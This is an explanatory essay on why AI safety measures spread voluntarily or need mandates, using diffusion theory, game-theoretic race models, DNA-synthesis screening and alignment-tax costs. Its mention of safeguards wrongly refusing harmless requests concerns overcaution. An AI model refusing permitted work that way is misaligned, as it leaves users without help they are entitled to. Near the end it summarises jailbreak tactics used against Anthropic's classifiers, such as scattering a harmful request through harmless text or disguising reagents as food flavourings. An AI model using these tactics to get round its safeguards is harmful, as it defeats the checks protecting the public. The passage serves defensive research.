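# Voluntary adoption of AI safety measures: what makes them spread, and which proposals need force

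## What voluntary adoption means and why safety measures struggle to get it

Voluntary adoption means using a safety measure when no law requires it. For example, a firm might choose to test its product, fit a guard or hold back a dangerous feature. Sociologists and economists have long studied why some innovations spread voluntarily and others stall, often by looking at farmers. The same question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where companies still choose most of their own safety practices.

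Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model by having people compare its answers, so that it learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method came partly out of research on making AI systems do what people intend. Chatbot makers adopted it within a few years, without any law requiring it, because it turned a raw text predictor into something customers wanted to use.

By the late 1950s, Live Science reports, the engineer Eugène Houdry had a rudimentary catalytic converter, a device that cleans a car's exhaust, but American carmakers did not install it. They began serious work on it only after Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975, according to *Milestones*, a chronology from the US Environmental Protection Agency.

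### Between free choice and law

The adopter is the person or firm that must use the measure and bear its cost, and may not be the one the measure protects. For example, carmakers had to fit catalytic converters, which gave the people of Los Angeles cleaner air.

A mandate legally requires adoption and penalizes refusal. Several kinds of pressure fall between an ordinary purchase and a mandate, and real cases usually mix them.

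| Pressure | How it works | What refusal costs |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The safer option is cheaper or better | A worse deal |
| Default | The maker ships the measure switched on | The trouble of switching it off |
| Customer demand | Buyers or insurers ask for the measure | Lost sales, dearer cover |
| Gatekeeper | A private party, such as a browser maker or cloud provider, makes the measure a condition of access | Loss of access |
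| Pledge | Firms promise in public to adopt | Embarrassment |
| Mandate | The law requires the measure | Fines, a ban, prosecution |

The first five rows all count as voluntary, even where the adopter feels it has little choice. The order is approximate. For example, a browser maker that blocks a website can hurt the site's owner more than a regulator who seldom inspects, and a pledge, which carries no legal penalty of its own, may bind less than any of the pressures listed above it.

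Counting adopters can also mislead, because some adoption is nominal, meaning that it exists on paper but doesn't change what the adopter does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but finds little evidence on how well the common voluntary measures work over the long term. A safety framework is a document on how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, ties stronger models to stronger safeguards. A company that posts a framework and then releases its models on the schedule it would have followed anyway has adopted it only nominally. Laws have the same problem, since many drivers left their seat belts unfastened even when the law required them to wear one.

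AI researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra cost, lost performance or delay of making an AI system safe, compared with an equally useful system made without that care. If a safeguard needs a tenth more computing power to give answers of the same quality, that extra tenth is the tax. Three months of additional testing is also a tax, and the delay can be the largest part of it. The tax can even be negative, which researchers call an alignment windfall. Learning from human feedback is an example, because it gave its adopters a net benefit.

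### Why prevention sells badly

The standard account of how new things spread comes from the American communication scholar Everett Rogers. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, drew on a literature that had by then grown to about 2,300 empirical studies, and picked out five attributes that affect how fast people take up an innovation:

- Relative advantage is the degree to which people think the innovation better than whatever it replaces. Profit counts, and so do a low initial cost, less discomfort, saved time and effort, and a reward that comes soon.
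- Compatibility is its fit with people's values, past experience and needs. American farmers prized high production, saw soil conservation as a threat to it, and adopted conservation practices very slowly.
- Complexity is how hard the innovation is to understand and use. This one slows adoption, while the other four speed it.
- Trialability is how easily people can try it on a small scale before they commit themselves.
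- Observability is how easily other people can see its results.

Adoption depends on how the adopter perceives each attribute, so a measure that experts rate highly may still not spread. Surveys of farmers and teachers give the strongest support to relative advantage, compatibility and complexity, and weaker support to the other two attributes. Most studies of relative advantage dealt with commercial farmers in the United States. Researchers usually measured the attributes after people had adopted, so the list has explained past adoption better than it has predicted future adoption.

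Researchers have long disagreed about how much profit determines the spread of an innovation, and the dispute bears on safety measures. The economist Zvi Griliches found that profitability alone explained about 30 percent of the variation in how fast hybrid corn spread, and he believed that economic variables would matter most in the long run. Rogers thought it ridiculous to treat profit as the sole cause. A later reanalysis of the same data concluded that profitability and compatibility complement each other. This seems sensible, since a cheap safety measure can still fail in a company that prizes speed. Even a good product can spread slowly. Iowa farmers took nine years on average to go from hearing about hybrid corn to deciding to adopt it. Safety measures that spread this slowly could fall behind leading AI systems, whose capabilities, as Bengio and colleagues note, improve from month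 to month.

Safety measures do badly on this list because they are what Rogers called preventive innovations, which people adopt now to lower the chance of an unwanted event later. His examples included insurance, inoculation, soil conservation and contraception. The benefit arrives at an unknown future time, so promoters struggle to demonstrate it and other people cannot easily observe it. *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (Rogers, 2002), a paper on preventing addiction, attributes the slow spread of such innovations partly to delayed rewards. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* (Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen, 2023) describes the outcome of successful prevention as a non-event. A company that tests a model for three months and then releases it without incident cannot show that the tests helped, because the model might have been harmless anyway.

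Yet the same two researchers found evidence against the rule. They expected that the preventive side of solar power (less climate change) would make Finnish households less willing to sign up for it. Among 284 people who completed a survey on an electricity company's website in 2021, it made them more willing, and it contributed more to the intention to adopt than any of Rogers's attributes. This deserves some weight, but not much, because the respondents chose to answer, they reported an intention and not a purchase, and the offers were cheap. One was a contract with a basic fee of about four euros a month. The result suggests that people will pay for prevention, even of a distant harm, when the price is small and they already care about the cause, but few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) face a choice that cheap.

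Paying people to adopt and having the government require adoption both have weaknesses. Rogers reviewed incentive schemes, mostly in family planning, and concluded that payments bring in more adopters but that these adopters have less reason to continue, which makes nominal adoption likely. Governments can require adoption, but they also answer to people who undervalue prevention. Kuperstein-Blasco and Mäkinen cite research in which voters rewarded politicians for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster prevention. Congress did act on car exhaust, but public concern about air pollution was already growing, and people could see smog.

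### When the harm falls on someone else

Insurance and inoculation are hard to sell even though they mainly protect the person who pays for them. Many AI safety measures lack that advantage because they protect people outside the company that pays. Economists call the harms these measures prevent external, because they fall on people outside the transaction and so are not reflected in the price.

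Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure. Their example is an AI system used to make sexual images of a person without consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and neither the developer's accounts nor the product's price reflects it. They add that a firm has less reason to invest in safety when the harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace, and harms from AI are often all three.

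A court can make a firm pay for the harm it causes to others, but it is unclear whether courts will do this for AI. Victims may struggle to connect an injury to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. The blame may also be divided among the developer of the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the user. Lawyers can work out who is responsible, but a developer deciding this month whether to spend more on testing can reasonably guess that it will never have to pay for most of the harm.

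Houdry's career is a small example. With carmakers uninterested, he built exhaust systems for indoor forklifts and industrial chimneys instead, according to Distillations, a history-of-science magazine. The forklifts fit this theory. The chemistry was much the same as for cars, but a forklift's fumes stay inside the buyer's building, where the buyer's own workers breathe them, while a car's fumes spread through the whole city. The chimneys fit the theory less well.

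Survey evidence suggests that the mismatch is general in AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts judged users and the general public the most exposed, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The groups with the most power to reduce the risks are therefore the least directly exposed to them.

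### The collective action problem between rivals

Competition is a further obstacle, and it would remain even if every executive cared about the public. Suppose two firms have similar models, and each can either spend three months testing for dangerous behaviour or release at once. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the firms' incentives.

Customers are worth 10 in all. If the two firms release at the same time, they get 5 each; if one waits, the early firm gets 8 and the late one 2. Testing costs 1. Each untested release does expected damage of 1 to each firm, through lawsuits and lost public trust in the whole industry, and 6 to outsiders.

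| | Firm B tests | Firm B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A tests** | A gets 4, B gets 4, outsiders lose 0 | A gets 0, B gets 7, outsiders lose 6 |
| **Firm A releases at once** | A gets 7, B gets 0, outsiders lose 6 | A gets 3, B gets 3, outsiders lose 12 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by testing and 7 by releasing at once. If B releases at once, A gets 0 by testing and 3 by releasing. A therefore does better by 3 if it releases at once, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 3 each, though each would have got 4 if both had tested. This is a collective action problem, in which each party's best individual choice leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice they could have made. Outsiders, who have no say in the decision, lose 12.

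The gap of 3 can be used to judge whether a remedy is large enough. If engineers made testing free, the gap would shrink only to 2 and both firms would still release without testing, because most of the tax is the customers a firm loses while it waits. It would lose none of them if its rival waited too. Both firms would test if an untested release drew a fine of more than 3, if the releasing firm had to pay outsiders for more than half of their loss, or if testing brought a benefit worth more than 3 that the firm could keep for itself.

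If the firms felt none of the damage, they would get 4 each if both tested and 5 each if both released, so they would no longer want a binding agreement to test, even one that bound both equally. External harm and rivalry therefore need separate treatment, because firms caught in a race have a common interest in an enforceable pledge that disappears when the harm falls wholly on strangers.

In 1969 the Department of Justice sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association. According to The Pop History Dig, a popular-history site, the companies were accused of agreeing for sixteen years not to compete on pollution controls, with none introducing a new device unless the others consented. The case was settled without a verdict. If the charge was right, though, the carmakers were not in the situation shown in the table above, because companies don't need a pact to stop rivals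 from doing something that only loses money. Presumably they feared that one company would fit a device and win customers with it, or show regulators that it could be done, and that the rest would then have to follow. Competition might have spread the converter, and the alleged agreement was a way to prevent that.

Real firms also meet more than once. They watch each other, employ people with their own views, and may lose customers who distrust them. A one-round game leaves all of this out, and it predicts less care than firms actually take. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers have adopted common safety measures without any law requiring them. They also report the pressure that the game describes, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing its market to a less cautious competitor. They see the same pressure between countries, which may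 hesitate to slow their own developers if they think others will not do the same.

Saeri and colleagues consulted experts who put competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. These estimates are beliefs, not measured frequencies, and the financial threshold is much easier to reach than the death toll. With pragmatic safeguards in place, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, and competitive dynamics was not one of them, so the experts seem to have thought racing was dangerous but fairly treatable.

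### Two responses

Some people conclude that they should build protection that people will want. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the blockchain Ethereum, calls his version defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that defend people, against cyberattacks or epidemics for example, ahead of those that help attackers. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he compared the situation to that of a traveller with a bear behind him and a fork ahead, who can't stand still but must avoid the road that leads somewhere terrible. Buterin takes the risk of extinction from AI seriously (he put it at 8 or 9 percent in that interview), but he also fears that an organisation powerful enough to control AI everywhere could become a tyranny from which nobody could escape. He therefore sees voluntary uptake as desirable in itself, and not only as a second-best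 to law. Entrepreneur First, a startup incubator, opened a programme for companies building defensive technologies, with living costs for founders and an option to invest $250,000 in each firm.

Michael Nielsen (2024) starts from a related idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* recasts AI alignment as the problem of aligning a whole liberal society, "including, crucially, the market", with safer technology. He suggests that public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to pursue that firms gave up on them without any formal ban, so a technology's commercial appeal depends partly on what a society does.

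This approach is attractive because it changes who the adopter is in the two-firm table. Nobody has to persuade a developer to protect strangers if the strangers can buy protection for themselves. A hospital that installs better security software, for example, is both adopter and beneficiary. Prevention is still hard to sell, as it usually is, but the external harm is no longer part of the problem.

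Two objections seem serious, and Nielsen raises both himself. The first is that it is often hard to tell which technologies are defensive. A missile shield protects a country, for example, but may also make it readier to strike first. The second is that some attacks may have no good defence. In his later essay, *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen considers cheap, easy methods of mass destruction that no protective technology could stop. He accepts that the only safeguard might then be to hold back the research that leads to them, which is not something a customer can buy.

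Others conclude that competition will defeat voluntary restraint wherever restraint is expensive, so only compulsion will work there. Their best evidence is the market-failure argument and the converter. (Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.) Opponents of compulsion reply that laws take years to draft while AI changes monthly, and that a rule written too early can lock in a useless practice. For example, some existing rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, although developers now get part of their gains from computing power used after training. Bostrom added that a ban on a profitable technology will leak. Nielsen replied that he keeps locks on his house even though they would not stop a determined burglar.

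Neither camp can be right about every measure. Which one is right depends on the facts of each proposal, and answering five questions reveals most of those facts. These questions come before any decision about pledges or mandates, because the answers determine how much of either a proposal needs.

1. How many must adopt it? A company that secures its own servers gains whatever its rivals do. Other measures pose a weakest-link problem, in which protection depends on the least careful participant, and for those the enthusiasm of the majority is little comfort.
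2. What does it cost the adopter? Money is the easy part to count. Lost performance and delay count too, and the cost of delay depends on whether rivals also wait.
3. What does the adopter gain? Only benefits that the adopter can keep will offset the cost in its own accounts, however large the benefit to everyone else.
4. Does it work while few have adopted it? Some measures are nearly useless until they reach a critical mass, the share of adopters above which further adoption pays for itself, and somebody has to carry them that far.
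5. Can buyers see it? If customers and insurers cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, they cannot pay the careful one more.

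## Work out how many must adopt it

How many adopters a measure needs depends on how their efforts combine. Each car with a clean exhaust reduces a city's air pollution a little, so every one helps and no single refusal matters much. But if twenty companies hold the same dangerous secret, one leak lets it out, however careful the other nineteen are.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer gave this difference its standard form in *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). He pointed out that the amount of a public good (something that benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it) can depend on the smallest or the largest individual contribution, and not only on the sum, as economists had usually assumed. Many safety measures need a fourth rule, under which there is no protection until contributions reach some minimum. In the formulas below, x₁ to xₙ are the efforts of n participants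 and X is the protection that everybody gets.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Each cleaner car removes its own share of the smog |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | The sea comes in over the lowest dyke on an island |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | One laboratory finds a vaccine and everyone can use it |
| Threshold | X = B if x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | A village raises money for a footbridge, which is no use half built |

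The dykes are Hirshleifer's example, according to *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*. In the last row, T is the minimum and B is the full benefit.

Suppose three firms put in efforts of 2, 6 and 10. Protection is 18 if efforts add up, 2 under the weakest-link rule and 10 under the best-shot rule. If the benefit requires a total of 15, the group gets all of it, but would lose all of it if the largest contributor cut back from 10 to 6. Now suppose a campaigner can persuade one firm to do one unit more. If efforts add up, the campaigner should choose whichever firm is easiest to persuade. Under the weakest-link rule, protection rises only if the firm at 2 does more, and under the best-shot rule, only if the firm at 10 does.

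Many real cases fall between a plain sum and a weakest link. Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, handled these by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and weighting each one: X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest link. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the three firms above get 2 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.5, and an extra unit from the firm contributing least raises X four times as much as one from the firm contributing most.

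### When people cooperate without being forced

The rule also affects who contributes. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models participants who each add effort until one more unit would cost them more than it brings in. When efforts add up, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost supplies all the effort and the others free ride, enjoying the protection without contributing. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant, so the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for all. If participants differ in their costs, a larger group is therefore more reliable when efforts add up but less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because it is more likely to include someone whose cost of care is very high.

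Hirshleifer argued that voluntary effort falls less short of the ideal when the outcome depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) than when it depends on the total, and falls furthest short when it depends on the largest (the best-shot rule). *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this in the laboratory, and the subjects behaved as predicted. People contribute more under the weakest-link rule because they can't rely on others to make up for what they don't do. For example, climbers on one rope check their knots without any law requiring it, because each of them would fall if a knot failed.

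Which of the two results holds depends on whether the participants want the protection about equally. In Varian's model, identical participants under the weakest-link rule reach the best level for the group on their own, however many of them there are. This can fail when a participant has little to lose. An AI developer that thinks a danger is imaginary, or expects the harm to fall on other people, is like a farmer on high ground who sees no reason to maintain a dyke.

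In the experiments for *All It Takes Is One* (2021), groups that did not know exactly how much effort they needed did especially badly under the weakest-link rule, where the others could not make up for one low contributor. The same uncertainty did not change contributions when everyone's efforts were added together.

### Twenty developers

Suppose for now that 20 AI developers decide independently whether to adopt a measure, and each adopts it with probability 0.95. The chance that all 20 adopt is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so a measure that needs every one of them will probably fail, even though each is very likely to adopt. But on average 19 of the 20 adopt, so if the developers are of similar size and protection adds up, the public can expect 95 percent of the protection that full adoption would give.

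| Chance that each developer adopts | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average protection if efforts add up | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance that all 20 adopt (weakest link) | almost 0 | 1 in a million | 1% | 36% |
| Chance that at least 16 adopt (threshold) | almost 0 | 0.6% | 63% | 99.7% |
| Chance that at least one adopts (best shot) | 88% | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

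For a 95 percent chance that all 20 adopt, each would have to be 99.7 percent likely to do so, and persuasion rarely achieves that. Newcomers also make unanimity harder. With 40 developers, each 95 percent likely to adopt, the chance that all adopt falls to 13 percent.

Real companies copy each other and hire each other's staff, so their decisions are not independent. This makes it more likely that all 20 adopt the measure than in the table. If they all followed one leader, the chance would again be 0.95, though they might also drop the measure together.

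A proposal's place in the table depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A developer that stops its chatbot from giving bad medical advice protects its own users whatever other chatbots do, so each developer that adopts the measure adds to the total benefit. Training a model to refuse help with weapons is closer to the weakest-link case, because someone refused by one model can ask another.

### Voluntary screening of DNA orders

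Makers of synthetic DNA have worked on a problem of this kind for about twenty years. A researcher sends one of these companies a sequence, a string of DNA's four chemical letters, and receives the physical molecule for research on, say, vaccines or cancer. The same service could supply parts of a dangerous virus. To screen an order, a company compares it with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff look into who the customer is and what the DNA is for, then decide whether to make it.

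Screening began without any law requiring it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s for gene makers to use voluntarily. The subject drew much more attention in 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA to a London flat. In 2009, five large providers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which had 23 members by 2022, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a report by the American research consortium EBRC.

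Under a common protocol, members check the complete sequence of every gene order against a database of regulated pathogens and screen their customers, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. A company must show that it can screen before joining, but EBRC notes that the consortium does not require another test afterwards.

The evidence shows little more than that members hold most of the world market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, puts their share at 80 percent and infers that about one order in five goes unscreened. But in 2009 GEN, a biotechnology trade magazine, had already given the five founders' share as 80 percent. The figure has stayed the same while membership has more than quadrupled, so either newer competitors took a lot of business or people have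 kept repeating an old number.

The share of companies is far smaller. About 200 firms worldwide sell DNA long enough to hold a gene, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, published by the think tank IFP. The consortium's 23 members in 2022 are equal to about 12 percent of that number. Some firms outside the consortium also screen, so the share of firms that screen is higher, though nobody has published a reliable count.

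### What screening costs, and why some firms skip it

Checking the sequence is now cheap. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, lists three free, open-source tools: the Common Mechanism, SecureDNA and SeqScreen Nano. IFP concludes that no provider in 2026 can credibly call this part too expensive.

Checking the customer costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while a reviewer working from an AI-prepared report cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order sells for $70 to $210, so a fresh manual check on every order would add 7 to 20 percent to the price, and an AI-assisted check would add about 0.6 to 1.7 percent.

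Some orders cost much more to screen than the average. In *AI to screen DNA orders*, a proposal for building such a system, Acelas reports that one flagged order can take trained staff several hours. At $54 an hour, the wage assumed in the study of customer checks, three hours cost $162, which is more than many orders bring in. Acelas also cites a 2015 estimate that 87 percent of screening time went on following up flagged customers. If that still holds, the free tools have removed most of the other 13 percent, so AI help with customer checks could matter more to small firms than another free sequence checker.

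Even when screening costs a DNA provider only a dollar or two, the provider gains almost nothing from it. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so providers think the risk is small. If it did happen, investigators would struggle to trace the DNA back to the company that made it, and the victims would mostly be strangers to that company. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA maker Ansa Biotechnologies, writes that screening delays orders and occasionally loses a sale, and warns that a provider that skips it may win the order instead.

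Gammack wants Congress to make screening compulsory, and has an interest in that outcome because a law would impose on Ansa's rivals a cost that Ansa already pays. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does mean the details of any rule deserve scrutiny. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists the risk of industry capturing its regulator among the main problems for screening policy.

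### Why the remaining firms matter more than their share

Most customers choose a provider for ordinary reasons such as price and delivery time, but the few people whom screening is meant to stop have a reason to look for one that does not screen. Refusing their order does little good if another company fills it. A small firm that does not screen can therefore undo much of the work of a large one that does, and its share of the problem can exceed its share of the market. Gammack makes the same complaint from inside the industry.

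IFP rejects, with good reason, the strict weakest-link view that screening by 199 firms out of 200 would be useless. It argues that screening can block an order, deter people from ordering, and leave records that help the police. The last two work even when coverage is incomplete, as long as a would-be attacker can't tell which firms screen.

IFP compares DNA screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police find stolen cars. Thieves could not see which cars had one, and car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2 percent of cars carried it. The comparison is useful but makes screening look more effective than it is. A car thief steals again and again, so a small risk each time soon adds up to an arrest, whereas someone who wants to start an epidemic may need to succeed only once. Nobody can check whether DNA screening deters people either,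 because the people it deters don't announce themselves.

The field guide's writers also built a model with Rocco Casagrande, a biosecurity specialist. It assigns a probability to each stage of an attempt to buy dangerous DNA, including whether fear of detection deters the buyer, whether the buyer meets a firm that screens, whether the screening works and whether the buyer tries again. In the model, raising coverage from 10 to 20 percent changed almost nothing, but protection improved quickly once coverage passed 50 to 60 percent. The writers chose 80 percent as their target for 2030. They say nothing special happens at exactly 80, and that 75 percent would already be far better than 30.

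So DNA screening seems to lie between a threshold and a weakest link. Where the bend falls depends on probabilities that the modellers had to choose, and they have an interest too, since their organisation funds work on screening. But the general shape is believable, because a buyer who can try again creates the same kind of multiplication as the weakest-link row of the table above, where the result stays close to zero until nearly everyone takes part.

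The target is a share of providers, not of orders, which makes it hard to meet. The United States has about 25 percent of gene-length providers, China 33 percent and the European Union 11 percent. Perfect laws in all three would cover 69 percent of providers, so meeting the target also requires laws or voluntary screening elsewhere. Laws in the United States and the European Union alone would cover 36 percent, which is on the flat part of the curve.

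IFP's reasoning is also a problem for anyone hoping that customers will reward careful firms. A public list of companies that screen would help them win business, but IFP advises against such lists because they would also show which companies don't screen.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The United States has moved furthest, by attaching conditions to research money. A 2024 framework told recipients of federal life-science funding to buy DNA only from providers that screen, but it let providers attest to their own screening. According to IFP, independent tests later showed that some firms that claimed to screen did it badly. A May 2025 executive order called for a new version, which the White House issued on November 5, 2026.

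NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes what suppliers must do to sell DNA to federally funded researchers. They must screen all but the shortest orders with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The institute will test suppliers as well as tools. A researcher who buys from a supplier that doesn't meet these terms can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

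It doesn't apply to buyers who take no federal money, and a supplier that serves only those buyers still has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend the duty to the rest of the market. Neither had passed by mid-November. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a letter asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

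The British government has named mandatory screening a priority, according to IFP, and the European Union included screening in its Biotech Act, a package that otherwise mostly loosens rules. But IFP reported in June 2026 that no mandate was yet in operation. It also cites a British cost-benefit analysis estimating that mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mainly through avoided pandemic losses.

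US funding already affects screening abroad to some extent. According to the field guide, one German provider said it had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins suggests that conditions on access to the American market may spread screening abroad through economic incentives rather than diplomacy. One example doesn't prove this, but the mechanism is plausible and would help most in countries without a screening law of their own.

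### Count the activity, then ask whom it stops

People who campaign for a safety measure often count signatures because that is easy to do. Suppose one of an industry's ten firms does 60 percent of the business. If the other nine sign, adoption looks nearly total but covers only 40 percent of the activity. Counting signatures can also understate adoption, as in DNA synthesis, where a small share of companies can handle a large share of orders. If a measure's benefits add up across firms, the share of activity is the better number. If careless or hostile people can avoid the measure by going to another firm, the share of firms matters too, and so does whether anyone can tell which firms have adopted it.

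Either number is only a starting point, because a signatory may cover only part of its business or do the job badly. In a hypothetical market where signatories have 80 percent of sales, apply the measure to 90 percent of those sales and catch 75 percent of what they should, the real coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.75, or 54 percent. The same calculation applies to AI. For the 12 companies with new or updated safety frameworks, the first number to find is the share of powerful models that those frameworks govern.

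A measure can be useful even if it has gaps. Gammack notes that some people order a dangerous sequence by accident, and a check at their usual supplier is enough to catch that. Similarly, some people who ask a chatbot for help in a bad moment would give up at the first refusal. For people like these, each new adopter adds protection roughly in proportion to its market share, while protection against someone patient and determined depends more on the weakest provider. An advocate who knows which group causes most of the harm can estimate how much a partial measure is worth.

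The estimate can also change over time. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, wrote for Sentinel Bio that technical advances in the previous six months had already made them change their strategy, and that screening might one day protect less than they had hoped. They still aim for the 80 percent target, but have started a programme on other points in the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and stocks of live pathogens. Adding a second barrier is sensible for any measure that many must adopt, since it can catch some of what the first one misses. It helps much less where a single reckless developer could do the damage alone, which is the fear behind proposals to limit the training of the most powerful models.

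## Measure what it costs the adopter, and cut it

A DNA provider can screen an ordinary order for a dollar or two, but some providers still don't, partly because screening delays orders and loses sales. Anyone who wants to make a measure cheaper first has to find out which of its costs is largest.

Around the start of 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, sorted the costs of alignment into three kinds in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

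- A performance tax is any drop in performance that alignment causes, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who give feedback.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model (one that can predict text but has had no training in how to behave) and having one aligned well enough to release.

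Leike also proposed a way to put a price on the performance tax. Suppose the aligned model does worse at some task, and the company makes up the difference by spending more computing on each answer. If it needs T percent more computing to get back to the old score, the tax is T percent. A company that always has to generate two answers and keep the better one pays 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the computing, a tax of 30 percent. (Leike's post puts this case at 40 percent, but those tasks would have needed one answer anyway.)

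Extra computing can't make up for every loss a safeguard causes. If a safeguard blocks a chemist's harmless question, for example, running the model again won't help. A usable list of an adopter's losses therefore needs more categories than Leike's three.

| Cost | Leike's kind | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Performance | Extra computing per answer |
| Lost capability | Performance | Change in score on each type of task |
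| Wrongly refused requests | Performance | Share of harmless requests refused, for each type of user |
| Delay | Time to deployment | Days added before release, and whether rivals also wait |
| Engineering work | Development | Staff time, data, training runs, upkeep |
| Effort asked of users | Performance, in the sense of usability | Extra steps, and how many people get them wrong |

Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since businesses that buy access to a model can easily switch to another. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Its rivals Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions and spread more widely, though Leike pointed out that the products differed in other ways too.

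### One safeguard's bill, before and after

Anthropic has published the cost of one of its safeguards at several stages of development, which companies rarely do. The safeguard protects its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" of allowed and forbidden content, which permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. It had Claude generate many examples from the constitution and used them to train small models called classifiers, which block forbidden material in users' prompts and Claude's responses.

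*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing Anthropic's prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and none found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, and Anthropic accepted that such a system might not be practical to deploy.

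A lighter version followed in February 2025. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak prompts, it cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It used 23.7 percent more computing than the unguarded model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That rise amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. One team found a universal jailbreak for the lighter version during a week-long public trial.

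*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round of work. Attackers had learned to scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or to have Claude disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents food flavourings. The researchers therefore began by replacing the separate checks on prompt and answer with one classifier that examined both together. This more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious weaknesses, but cost 50 percent more.

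They then cut the cost in two steps. First, they put a small classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run. It checks all traffic and passes only the suspicious tenth to the large one. If the large classifier costs 1 per exchange, the pair costs about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77 percent of that, so it was the obvious part to replace next.

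Its replacement was a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude already produces internally while writing an answer. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while even the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion when run as a separate classifier. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier.

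| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| One classifier for prompt and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
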